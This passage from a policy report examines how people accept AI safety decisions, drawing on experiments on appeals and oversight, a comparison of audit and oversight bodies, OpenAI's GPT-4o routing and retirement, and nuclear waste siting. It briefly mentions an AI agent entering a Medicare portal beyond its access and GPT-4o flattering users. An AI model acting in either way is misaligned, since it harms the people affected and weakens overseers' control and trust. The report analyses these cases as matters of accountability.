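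*Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services* (Horvath, James and colleagues, 2023) reports a conjoint experiment in which 2,143 people in the United Kingdom chose between pairs of AI-assisted systems for processing permits. Everyone judged systems for work visas. Half also judged systems for parking permits based on where people lived, which left officials little discretion, and the other half judged systems for permits based on need and caring duties, which left officials a lot.

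The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people would choose a system, in percentage points.

| Feature | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No right of appeal, compared with a right of appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| Algorithm 99% accurate, compared with 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| No information about the algorithm, compared with information on request | −3 | −5 | −3 |
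| Humans make 75% of the decision, compared with none | +4 | +3 | +1 |
| Private company built the algorithm, compared with the government | −5 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Personal data not kept or shared, compared with shared across departments | Not tested | +7 | +8 |

For parking permits that depended on need, removing the right of appeal reduced support for a system slightly more than cutting wrong decisions from one in five to one in a hundred increased it. For visas, the right of appeal affected support half as much as the same improvement in accuracy. Participants may have minded losing it less because they would never apply for a British visa themselves.

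Human involvement mattered far less. Of the two smaller effects in that row, the 3-point gain is only weakly significant and the 1-point gain is indistinguishable from zero. Horvath and colleagues had expected human involvement to make people more forgiving of a system's other faults, such as inaccuracy or the lack of an appeal, but found little evidence of this. People seem to want a way to get a wrong decision corrected, and seem not to assume that an official's presence provides one.

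The private developer's 5-point penalty is modest, but the Home Office ran the visa system in every version. An AI company that decides who may use a powerful cyber tool has much more authority than a contractor that writes software, and the experiment cannot show what people would think of that. Participants also clearly disliked wider data sharing. An AI company could meet the same objection if it collects identity documents to screen users for restricted access and then keeps the documents for other purposes.

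The fieldwork took place in December 2019, almost three years before the release of ChatGPT, so opinions on AI may have changed since. Participants also saw every feature listed in a table, whereas most users find out whether they can appeal only after something has gone wrong.

### Oversight, audits and appeals

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin tested oversight of government algorithms. On a scale from −100 to +100, 294 American participants rated invented decisions about matters such as pothole repair, policing, healthcare and parole. Each description gave the share of decisions that turned out to be wrong, from 10 to 50 percent.

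Compared with only notifying citizens that a computer program made the decisions, hiring a professional to oversee them raised perceived legitimacy by 11 points, while providing neither notice nor oversight lowered it by 23. The 34-point gap between oversight and neither measure was about as large as the effect of cutting the error rate by 30 percentage points. Oversight raised legitimacy more when the stakes were higher, by 19 points for parole and 17 for policing. For potholes it added only about 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

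Part of that gap may come from the wording. Participants in the condition with no safeguards were told explicitly that the organisation did not notify citizens or provide oversight. Real organisations do not announce that they lack these safeguards, so people may react less strongly in practice.

Martin and Waldman found a different pattern for companies. In a survey that did not mention whether the outcome was good or bad, an appeal to a review board raised legitimacy by 4.5 points on a 200-point scale compared with notice alone, while human oversight lowered it by 6.5 and an annual outside audit lowered it by 3. In their survey about outcomes, the audit had a positive effect, but it was also very small.

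Human oversight may have helped in the government study because participants knew the algorithm made many mistakes that a person could catch, whereas the company study mentioned no error rates. Or people may expect an employee to side with the company. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell.

Appeals helped most when the result was bad. In a survey that mentioned no safeguards, decisions with bad outcomes had an average legitimacy score of −4. In a later survey, the average was 18 for decisions with bad outcomes that people could appeal. Good outcomes scored between 33 and 36 in both surveys. The surveys had different participants, so this comparison is less reliable than one within a single survey. Neither sample was representative of the American public.

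A person could appeal against a suspended account or a rejected application, but it is less clear who could appeal against a release threshold, or to whom. No experiment here tested that kind of appeal, or penalties, which were the part of accountability missing in the Medicare case. An audit can make a system safer without making it more popular, so the weak results for audits do not mean that audits are useless. But an audit probably won't win over a company's critics, even though most Americans tell pollsters that they want independent safety standards.

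### The instruments now in use

Several kinds of body can now question an AI safety decision. The table compares five of them, including Australia's planned regulator.

| Instrument | Independence | Access | Power to sanction | Appeal for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety boards, such as OpenAI's | Low, because they belong to the company | Internal test results | The board can reverse management's decisions | None |
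| Embedded outside evaluators | Partial, because the company invites them | Potentially deep, on agreed terms | None beyond publicity | None |
| White House accord | Partial, because companies agree to outside assessments | No legal guarantee | None in law | None in law |
| EU AI Office | High, as a public authority | Can demand documents and test models | Fines, and orders to restrict or withdraw a model | Businesses that build on a model can complain |
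| Australia's planned regulator | High, as a public authority | Independent testing of models | "Significant" penalties | Not yet settled |

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company and follow its model development over time. Anthropic committed to the idea in September 2026, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator inside OpenAI in August might have seen the record of the Medicare breach and asked why nobody had told the Australians. The terms of the evaluator's agreement with OpenAI would have determined whether the evaluator could tell them. Similar terms limited what METR and Redwood Research could publish about the Hugging Face attack.

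The White House accord of 29 September 2026 covers six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They agreed to outside safety assessments and stricter internal controls in place of new federal rules, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). A company that skipped an assessment would break no law, but it might lose the president's goodwill, which matters to companies that want government contracts and permission to build data centres. That pressure depends on current politics and doesn't help an ordinary person with a complaint.

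State laws make outside checks less dependent on developers' goodwill. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so developers there will no longer be able to decline them. California's registry of auditors addresses a different problem, that buyers and the public have little idea who is competent to audit an AI developer. A registry can exclude unqualified firms, but it does not by itself give listed auditors a right of access. Annual audits also suit slow-moving problems better than fast ones, because a developer could replace the model under examination between visits.

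The EU has the strongest powers in force. Since August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge a fine in court. But the Act is aimed at models that companies put on the European market, so it is doubtful whether it covers an unreleased agent like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

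Appeals are the weakest part of all five, although the experiments suggest that people value them more than audits or human oversight. Abiri proposes that reviewers have access to the relevant information and that a successful appeal correct the rule as well as the individual result. If a filter wrongly blocks a hospital's security team, for example, restoring only that team's access would leave every other hospital with the same problem. Companies could set up such a system for account bans and refused applications without waiting for a new law. They have more reason to hesitate about allowing appeals against release decisions, because rivals could use them to delay a launch.

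### A pledge that its author could revise

Companies also try to bind themselves in advance. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause developing more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate for them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed the pledge. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

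Anthropic's main reason for replacing the pledge was that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if others carried on, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. It had hoped its commitments would encourage rivals and governments to adopt similar ones, but governments had moved slowly. The company also argued that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could meet some of the strictest security requirements alone. It replaced the pledge with published safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

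There is a reasonable case for the change. A promise that a company does not expect to keep misleads everyone who relies on it, and Anthropic announced the revision openly instead of quietly breaking its word. OpenAI's framework makes a similar allowance for competition. But a pledge to pause matters only when a company has a strong reason not to pause, and competition is the most likely reason. People who trusted Anthropic because of the pledge lost its protection in the situation where they might have needed it.

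In Bovens's terms, Anthropic explained itself, and journalists and campaigners could question and criticise it, though none of them could block the change. California's disclosure law requires a large developer to publish material changes to its safety framework with a justification, but the company still decides what to change.

The company's position shifted again within months. Claims Journal reports that after the summer's security incidents, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to slow development of the most advanced models. People who welcomed this promise had no more power to enforce it than the earlier one. A company could make a pledge more credible by committing to give a year's notice before weakening it, or by letting an outside body veto changes, but it would then risk being stuck with a rule that no longer made sense.

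### Captured auditors and empty audits

One objection to outside checks is that auditors can end up serving the companies they check. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that causes trouble. The danger is greater in AI because few organisations can evaluate frontier models, and they depend on developers for access. Even an unpaid evaluator may soften a report to be invited back. The METR and Redwood investigators acknowledged a similar pressure.

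Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that this problem is real and can be reduced. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

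AI regulators could copy all three changes, and a registry would be a natural place to assign auditors from. Rechecking would be harder than it is for a chimney, which a second inspector can measure with a standard instrument. Two competent teams can test the same AI model and reach different conclusions, as OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute did with GPT-6 Astra. A small pool of auditors would also make random assignment less meaningful.

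Audits can become a formality even when the auditor is honest. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors tend to examine an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself. An AI auditor might confirm that a developer has a safety committee, held the required meetings and followed its own framework without testing the model. Legislators can reduce this risk by requiring auditors to run their own tests and list publicly what they could not examine. Checking the paperwork still has some use, because an auditor who compared OpenAI's records with its promises might have noticed that a known break-in had gone unreported for weeks.

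### Penalties and the incentive to stay silent

Heavy penalties could make companies less willing to disclose incidents. If Services Australia might never have found the breach by itself, OpenAI could have kept quiet, and a large fine for disclosing it would encourage the next company to stay silent. Bovens's aims conflict here because punishment may deter recklessness but also deprive regulators of the information they need to learn from incidents.

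The usual reply is to punish concealment more heavily than the breach itself. Suppose the fine for a breach is $10 million, a company that reports in time pays half, and outsiders would discover one concealed breach in ten. Reporting then costs $5 million and staying silent costs $1 million on average, so the extra fine for concealment would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting cheaper. If outsiders discovered half of all concealed breaches, any extra fine would be enough. Better detection therefore reduces the need for very large fines, and embedded evaluators and protected whistleblowers are more likely to provide it than a regulator that only tests finished models.

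Waiving the fine for every company that reports would solve the incentive problem, but it would let a company run reckless tests without penalty if it confessed each time. American aviation has a compromise in which pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Australia seems to be moving in a similar direction, because it is expected to give companies that report in time some protection from penalties.

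Much will depend on the length of the reporting period, which the government had not settled as of November. A deadline of a few days would force companies to report before they understood what had happened, and officials would receive some false alarms. A longer deadline would give companies time to establish the facts first. OpenAI took that time in August, and meanwhile anyone else who found the flaw in the Medicare portal could have exploited it.

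## When safety measures are rejected

People who reject a safety measure usually object both to what they lose and to how the measure was imposed. These complaints are hard to separate, so the most useful evidence comes from cases where the process differed but the loss was similar, or the reverse. OpenAI's handling of GPT-4o and the search for nuclear waste burial sites both allow a few such comparisons.

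### Three decisions about GPT-4o

OpenAI made three decisions about GPT-4o between August 2025 and February 2026, and only one of them was clearly a safety measure.

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* present this as a product change that simplified ChatGPT into a single system that would automatically choose between fast and slower models. The programmer Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. On 8 August, Sam Altman announced that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and on 12 August he promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. He later admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work "was a mistake", according to Built In's *How OpenAI Alienated Its Best Users With ChatGPT-5*.

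On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user showed signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. OpenAI said that reasoning models take longer to answer and follow safety guidelines more consistently. The company had good reason to act, because ChatGPT had gone along with some users' delusions and OpenAI faced a wrongful-death lawsuit, as *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* reports.

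Users noticed the switching in late September. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a router for "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The router worked message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model only if the user asked. The Decoder pointed out that these topics went beyond the acute distress covered by the original announcement. Many conversations are emotional without being dangerous, such as one about a divorce or a death scene in a novel.

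OpenAI announced the routing on its website more than three weeks in advance, but the announcement described a narrower measure. The complaint that routing came without notice is therefore only partly right. OpenAI told users nothing at the moment of the switch and gave them no way to turn the router off. A subscriber quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* complained of "silent overrides". Another, in the forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, suspected a bug even after OpenAI's support staff had explained the test. OpenAI had drawn on more than 90 physicians in 30 countries for its research on mental health conversations, but its announcement does not mention consulting people who used the chatbot for emotional support.

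On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced its final decision to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) justified the removal by saying that newer models now had the warmth and creative range that users had missed, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share may understate the model's popularity, because free users could not choose it.

The announcement gave no safety reason. Yet Wu notes that in August 2025 OpenAI had listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. If that concern contributed to the withdrawal, users never had a chance to dispute it. OpenAI also let business and education customers keep GPT-4o inside their customised chatbots until 3 April, seven weeks longer than individual subscribers could.

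### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a paper for CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, covers the first wave of protest. Lai studied 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, which 381 accounts wrote between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27 percent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it as a tool.

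Lai wanted to know why private disappointment turned into a public campaign. To find out, Lai scored each post by how strongly it described a loss of choice:

- 0: no mention of lost choice.
- 1: an implied disruption.
- 2: an explicit statement that OpenAI had removed a choice.
- 3: coercive language, such as "forced" or "imposed".

Lai separately recorded whether a post protested in terms of rights, consent or a say in decisions. Such protests appeared in 27.7 percent of posts that scored at least 1 and 14.9 percent of the others, a ratio of 1.85. For posts that scored at least 2, the ratio was 2.05. Expressions of grief and betrayal were not clearly more common in either group. Lai concludes that the loss of choice led people to express their grievances as claims about rights.

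The stronger ratio depends on very few posts. Just over half of the 31 posts that scored 3 used the language of rights, but the 41 posts that scored 2 did so no more often than posts with lower scores. Without those 16 or so angry posts, little of the effect would remain. The two measures also overlap in meaning, since someone who writes that OpenAI "forced" a change on them is already complaining about consent. The word lists that produced the scores also missed most of the posts that human readers classed as mentioning lost choice.

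Lai acknowledges other limits. The posts came from a vocal group on one platform, and ten accounts wrote 28.1 percent of them. The link is a correlation, so it cannot show that losing a choice caused anyone to protest. The nine days studied also ended weeks before routing began, so the study contains no evidence about how users react to a safety measure.

Wu's data consist of 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. They run to the end of March 2026 and cover both routing and the final withdrawal of GPT-4o. Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o and the demands they made. Nearly half of the reasons concerned personal experience, such as trust in the model, its style or a history of working with it. Eighteen percent concerned users' rights and the legitimacy of OpenAI's decisions, and only about one in ten posts that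 gave a reason relied on rights alone.

The demands were more procedural. Of the posts that made demands, 46 percent wanted OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, and 42 percent wanted it to keep or restore GPT-4o. For each demand, the table shows the percentage of posts making it that also gave a particular reason.

| Demand | Posts | Trust in or bond with the model | Its style and quality | No equal replacement | Users' rights and legitimacy |
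|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or restore GPT-4o | 11,613 | 24.7 | 17.4 | 16.6 | 24.7 |
| Stop interfering with the model's behaviour | 5,746 | 12.3 | 30.5 | 39.2 | 15.2 |
| Make transitions fairer | 3,203 | 7.4 | 13.2 | 48.4 | 43.9 |
| Hold OpenAI accountable | 12,748 | 8.9 | 5.8 | 15.7 | 37.9 |
| Let users choose | 5,463 | 10.7 | 10.0 | 17.4 | 50.4 |

Objections to routing fall mainly in the second row, along with objections to other filters and settings. People who made this demand mostly argued that the replies had got worse, and only 15 percent appealed to rights. In the last two rows, rights were the most common reason. Perhaps people feel a loss and then argue about procedure, because a company can dismiss a matter of taste more easily than a complaint about consent.

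These figures are rough. Wu, an independent researcher, has not finished checking the classification. So far the checks cover only the reasons, using 200 posts and one human reader.

### Did the process or the loss drive the reaction?

OpenAI followed a better procedure in February 2026 than in August 2025, giving advance notice and publishing its reasons. Wu still found that posting peaked around the February withdrawal. This suggests that the loss mattered a great deal, although other things had changed too. The withdrawal was now final, the campaign had had six months to organise, and some users may have felt that 15 days was not the "plenty of notice" Altman had promised.

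OpenAI removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, with the same notice and much the same explanation, but no campaign of similar size formed to save them. The procedure was identical, so the difference came from people's attachment to GPT-4o.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the campaign against GPT-4o's removal as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost capability. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which would make the attachment itself a safety problem. On that view, the size of the protest is weak evidence of whether OpenAI was right to act. But many users also had practical complaints. Lai quotes one who used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow".

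The way OpenAI retired GPT-4o probably made a painful loss worse for users. Wu describes how OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch, and how a member of its technical staff publicly hoped the model would die soon. About 13 percent of the posts that made a demand objected to insulting portrayals, for instance of users as addicted or deluded. Lind and Tyler's theory about respect predicts this reaction. OpenAI could have avoided the offence without reducing safety.

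OpenAI could also have labelled each switched reply with the name of the model that wrote it. That would have addressed the complaint about secrecy without giving anyone their preferred model back. But a person in crisis might take the label as a rebuff, or reword the message to avoid the switch. OpenAI could have tested for this by showing labels to a random half of its users, which would also have shown how much of the anger came from the secrecy.

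The company has since lengthened some of its notice periods. In May 2026 it gave users 30 days' warning before removing GPT-4.5 and 90 days before removing o3.

### Choosing who gets a dangerous tool

Restricted release raises a different problem because most people who go without the system never had it. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release to the public and gave it to roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. Schneier (2026) reports in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the model had found thousands of software flaws, including one that was 27 years old, and had turned weaknesses in Firefox into 181 usable attacks.

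The company was worried about large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks that year, according to Nolan (2026). Willison (2026) quotes its argument that other developers would soon have similar models and some might not be careful with them. Giving defenders early access would let them repair their software first. Outsiders benefit too, because a hospital that runs Windows is safer once Microsoft has fixed it. The clearest losers are small software makers outside the programme and security firms whose competitors are in it.

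Critics focus on who made the choice. SoftwareSeni's company blog post *Inside Project Glasswing and the Geopolitical Fight Over Mythos 5 Access* argues that no institution has clear authority to decide who gets frontier AI, or on what terms. Anthropic says that all the partners it added later maintain code that could cause catastrophic harm if successfully attacked. It estimates that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

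That criterion is sensible, and it does not simply reward size, since some partners are non-profits that maintain widely used code. But Anthropic chose the criterion, made the estimates and picked the partners. Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. So much of the internet runs on Amazon's cloud business that it would belong on almost any list, but outsiders cannot confirm that commercial ties played no part in less obvious choices. The selected companies' lead over their competitors also grows the longer the restriction lasts.

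Expanding the programme reduces the loss from exclusion but leaves Anthropic in charge. SoftwareSeni says the programme grew to around 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. If critics mainly wanted access, each expansion should have satisfied some of them, but even admitting every applicant would not resolve an objection to Anthropic's authority. The published objections are commentary, not surveys of excluded organisations, so they cannot show which complaint is more common.

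Anthropic could address part of the objection about authority without revealing any software flaws. It could publish its criteria in advance, give reasons when it refuses an applicant, and let someone outside the company review refusals.

### Nuclear waste and the right to refuse

Governments have spent decades looking for places to bury nuclear waste, and they have used very different procedures. Most specialists consider deep burial safer in the long run than leaving the waste at power stations, but few people want it buried near their homes.

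The United States imposed a nuclear waste site on Nevada. A 1982 law required the Department of Energy to compare several locations, but in 1987, before the comparison was finished, Congress told the department to study only Yucca Mountain. Nevadans called the 1987 law the "Screw Nevada bill". The state's governor vetoed the site in 2002, and Congress overrode him. The department applied for a licence in 2008, but the Obama administration abandoned the project two years later, after the government had spent about $15 billion.

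Sweden began in a similar way. In the 1980s, local people protested against test drilling by SKB, the waste company owned by the nuclear industry. In 1992 SKB instead invited municipalities to volunteer. They could withdraw during the investigations and veto the final decision, and the national government could override a veto only in narrow circumstances. Two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, voted no in local referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. It eventually chose Forsmark, in the municipality of Östhammar, whose council consented in 2020.

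Finnish municipalities have an absolute veto over nuclear waste repositories. Eurajoki's council accepted one by 20 votes to 7 in January 2000, and the national parliament approved it the next year by 159 votes to 3.

Local consent may not be the only reason for the difference. Both successful municipalities already had nuclear power stations, so residents knew the industry and many worked in it. Eurajoki also receives a large part of its tax income from its plant. Nevada had no nuclear power station, and its main experience of nuclear technology was decades of bomb tests. Swedes and Finns also tend to trust their public institutions. By contrast, Paul Slovic, James Flynn and Mark Layman argued in *Science* in 1991 that distrust of those managing the waste lay behind much of the opposition in the United States.

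The votes in Storuman and Malå help separate these explanations. The company, the country and the right to refuse were broadly the same as in Östhammar, but neither place had a nuclear power station, and voters in both said no. A fair procedure was therefore not enough to win acceptance. It may still have helped, because SKB showed that it would respect a refusal, so later volunteers could take its promise more seriously.

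An American case suggests that national distrust is not decisive either. In the early 1970s, local leaders in Carlsbad, New Mexico, invited the federal government to consider burying waste from the nuclear weapons programme nearby. The state was more doubtful, but it obtained independent technical oversight, and the site opened in 1999 under the same department that failed at Yucca Mountain. Here too, consent is hard to separate from the need for jobs, since Carlsbad's potash mines were in decline.

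Compensating people for a safety measure does not always make them more willing to accept it. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village under consideration for a nuclear waste repository, whether they would accept it. About 51 percent said yes. When the researchers added an offer of yearly payments, support fell to about 25 percent. Some people who would have accepted the repository as a civic duty seem to have objected to being paid for it. In Sweden, under a 2009 agreement, the municipality that the nuclear waste company SKB did not choose received three-quarters of the promised investment, so the money did not look like payment for accepting the repository.

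The Scandinavian processes worked partly by letting unwilling places drop out until they found willing ones, and they may have persuaded few people who were firmly opposed. Some AI safety measures could also rely on volunteers. For example, a developer could try a strict new filter on business customers who agree to test it. Routing is a harder case, because people in acute distress may be the least likely to sign up for it. Volunteering is impossible for a release threshold, because it exposes everyone to the same risk. The timescales also differ greatly, since Swedish consent took 28 years and an AI model may be obsolete within one.

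### Closed decisions that drew little protest

OpenAI has also acted without notice and faced little opposition. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, and users soon complained that the model had started flattering them. On 29 April OpenAI announced that it had reversed the update. That June it withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it, because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content. It explained that decision in one sentence of its release notes.

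Neither decision involved public consultation, and nothing like #keep4o followed. The reversal in April gave people back a version of GPT-4o they preferred, while the replacement in August took the model away. OpenAI made both changes without warning, so the outcome explains the different reactions better than the procedure does. Hardly anyone had had time to get used to the new version of o4-mini, and many users may never have heard of that decision. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern, as do the Swedish experiments, in which outcomes affected acceptance far more than procedures did.

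### Open processes that ended in refusal

In 2008 the British government invited communities to volunteer for a nuclear waste repository. Two boroughs in Cumbria, Allerdale and Copeland, came forward with the county council, and several years of meetings and consultation followed. Conditions looked favourable in Copeland, which contains Sellafield, the country's largest nuclear site and a major local employer. A 2012 poll found that 68 percent of Copeland residents supported continuing the search.

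In January 2013 both boroughs voted to continue, but the county's cabinet voted 7 to 3 to stop, which ended the process under the agreed rules. County leaders worried about the area's reputation, which matters to tourism in the Lake District, and pointed out that the right to withdraw later was not yet written into law. The process failed despite familiarity, jobs and openness, partly because county leaders did not trust a promise that the government could take back.

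Wolfenschiessen's repository failed for another reason. Voters in its canton, Nidwalden, rejected the project in 1995 and again in 2002. The canton held the veto rather than the village, and people further away had less to gain from the jobs and payments. At Yucca Mountain, officials in the surrounding county largely supported a project that the rest of Nevada opposed. In both cases the result depended on whose consent counted. AI developers would face an extreme version of this question, because a frontier model can affect people in every country.

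A well-designed procedure can still end in a refusal. If people cannot refuse, the decision-maker is free to ignore them, which lowered acceptance in the Flemish mini-public experiment. But authorities find refusals hard to accept. After the second vote in Nidwalden, Switzerland abolished the cantonal veto over nuclear waste sites and left voters with the possibility of a national referendum. An AI company that gave the public a veto over releases could withdraw it just as easily after the first refusal, unless a law or an outside body prevented it.
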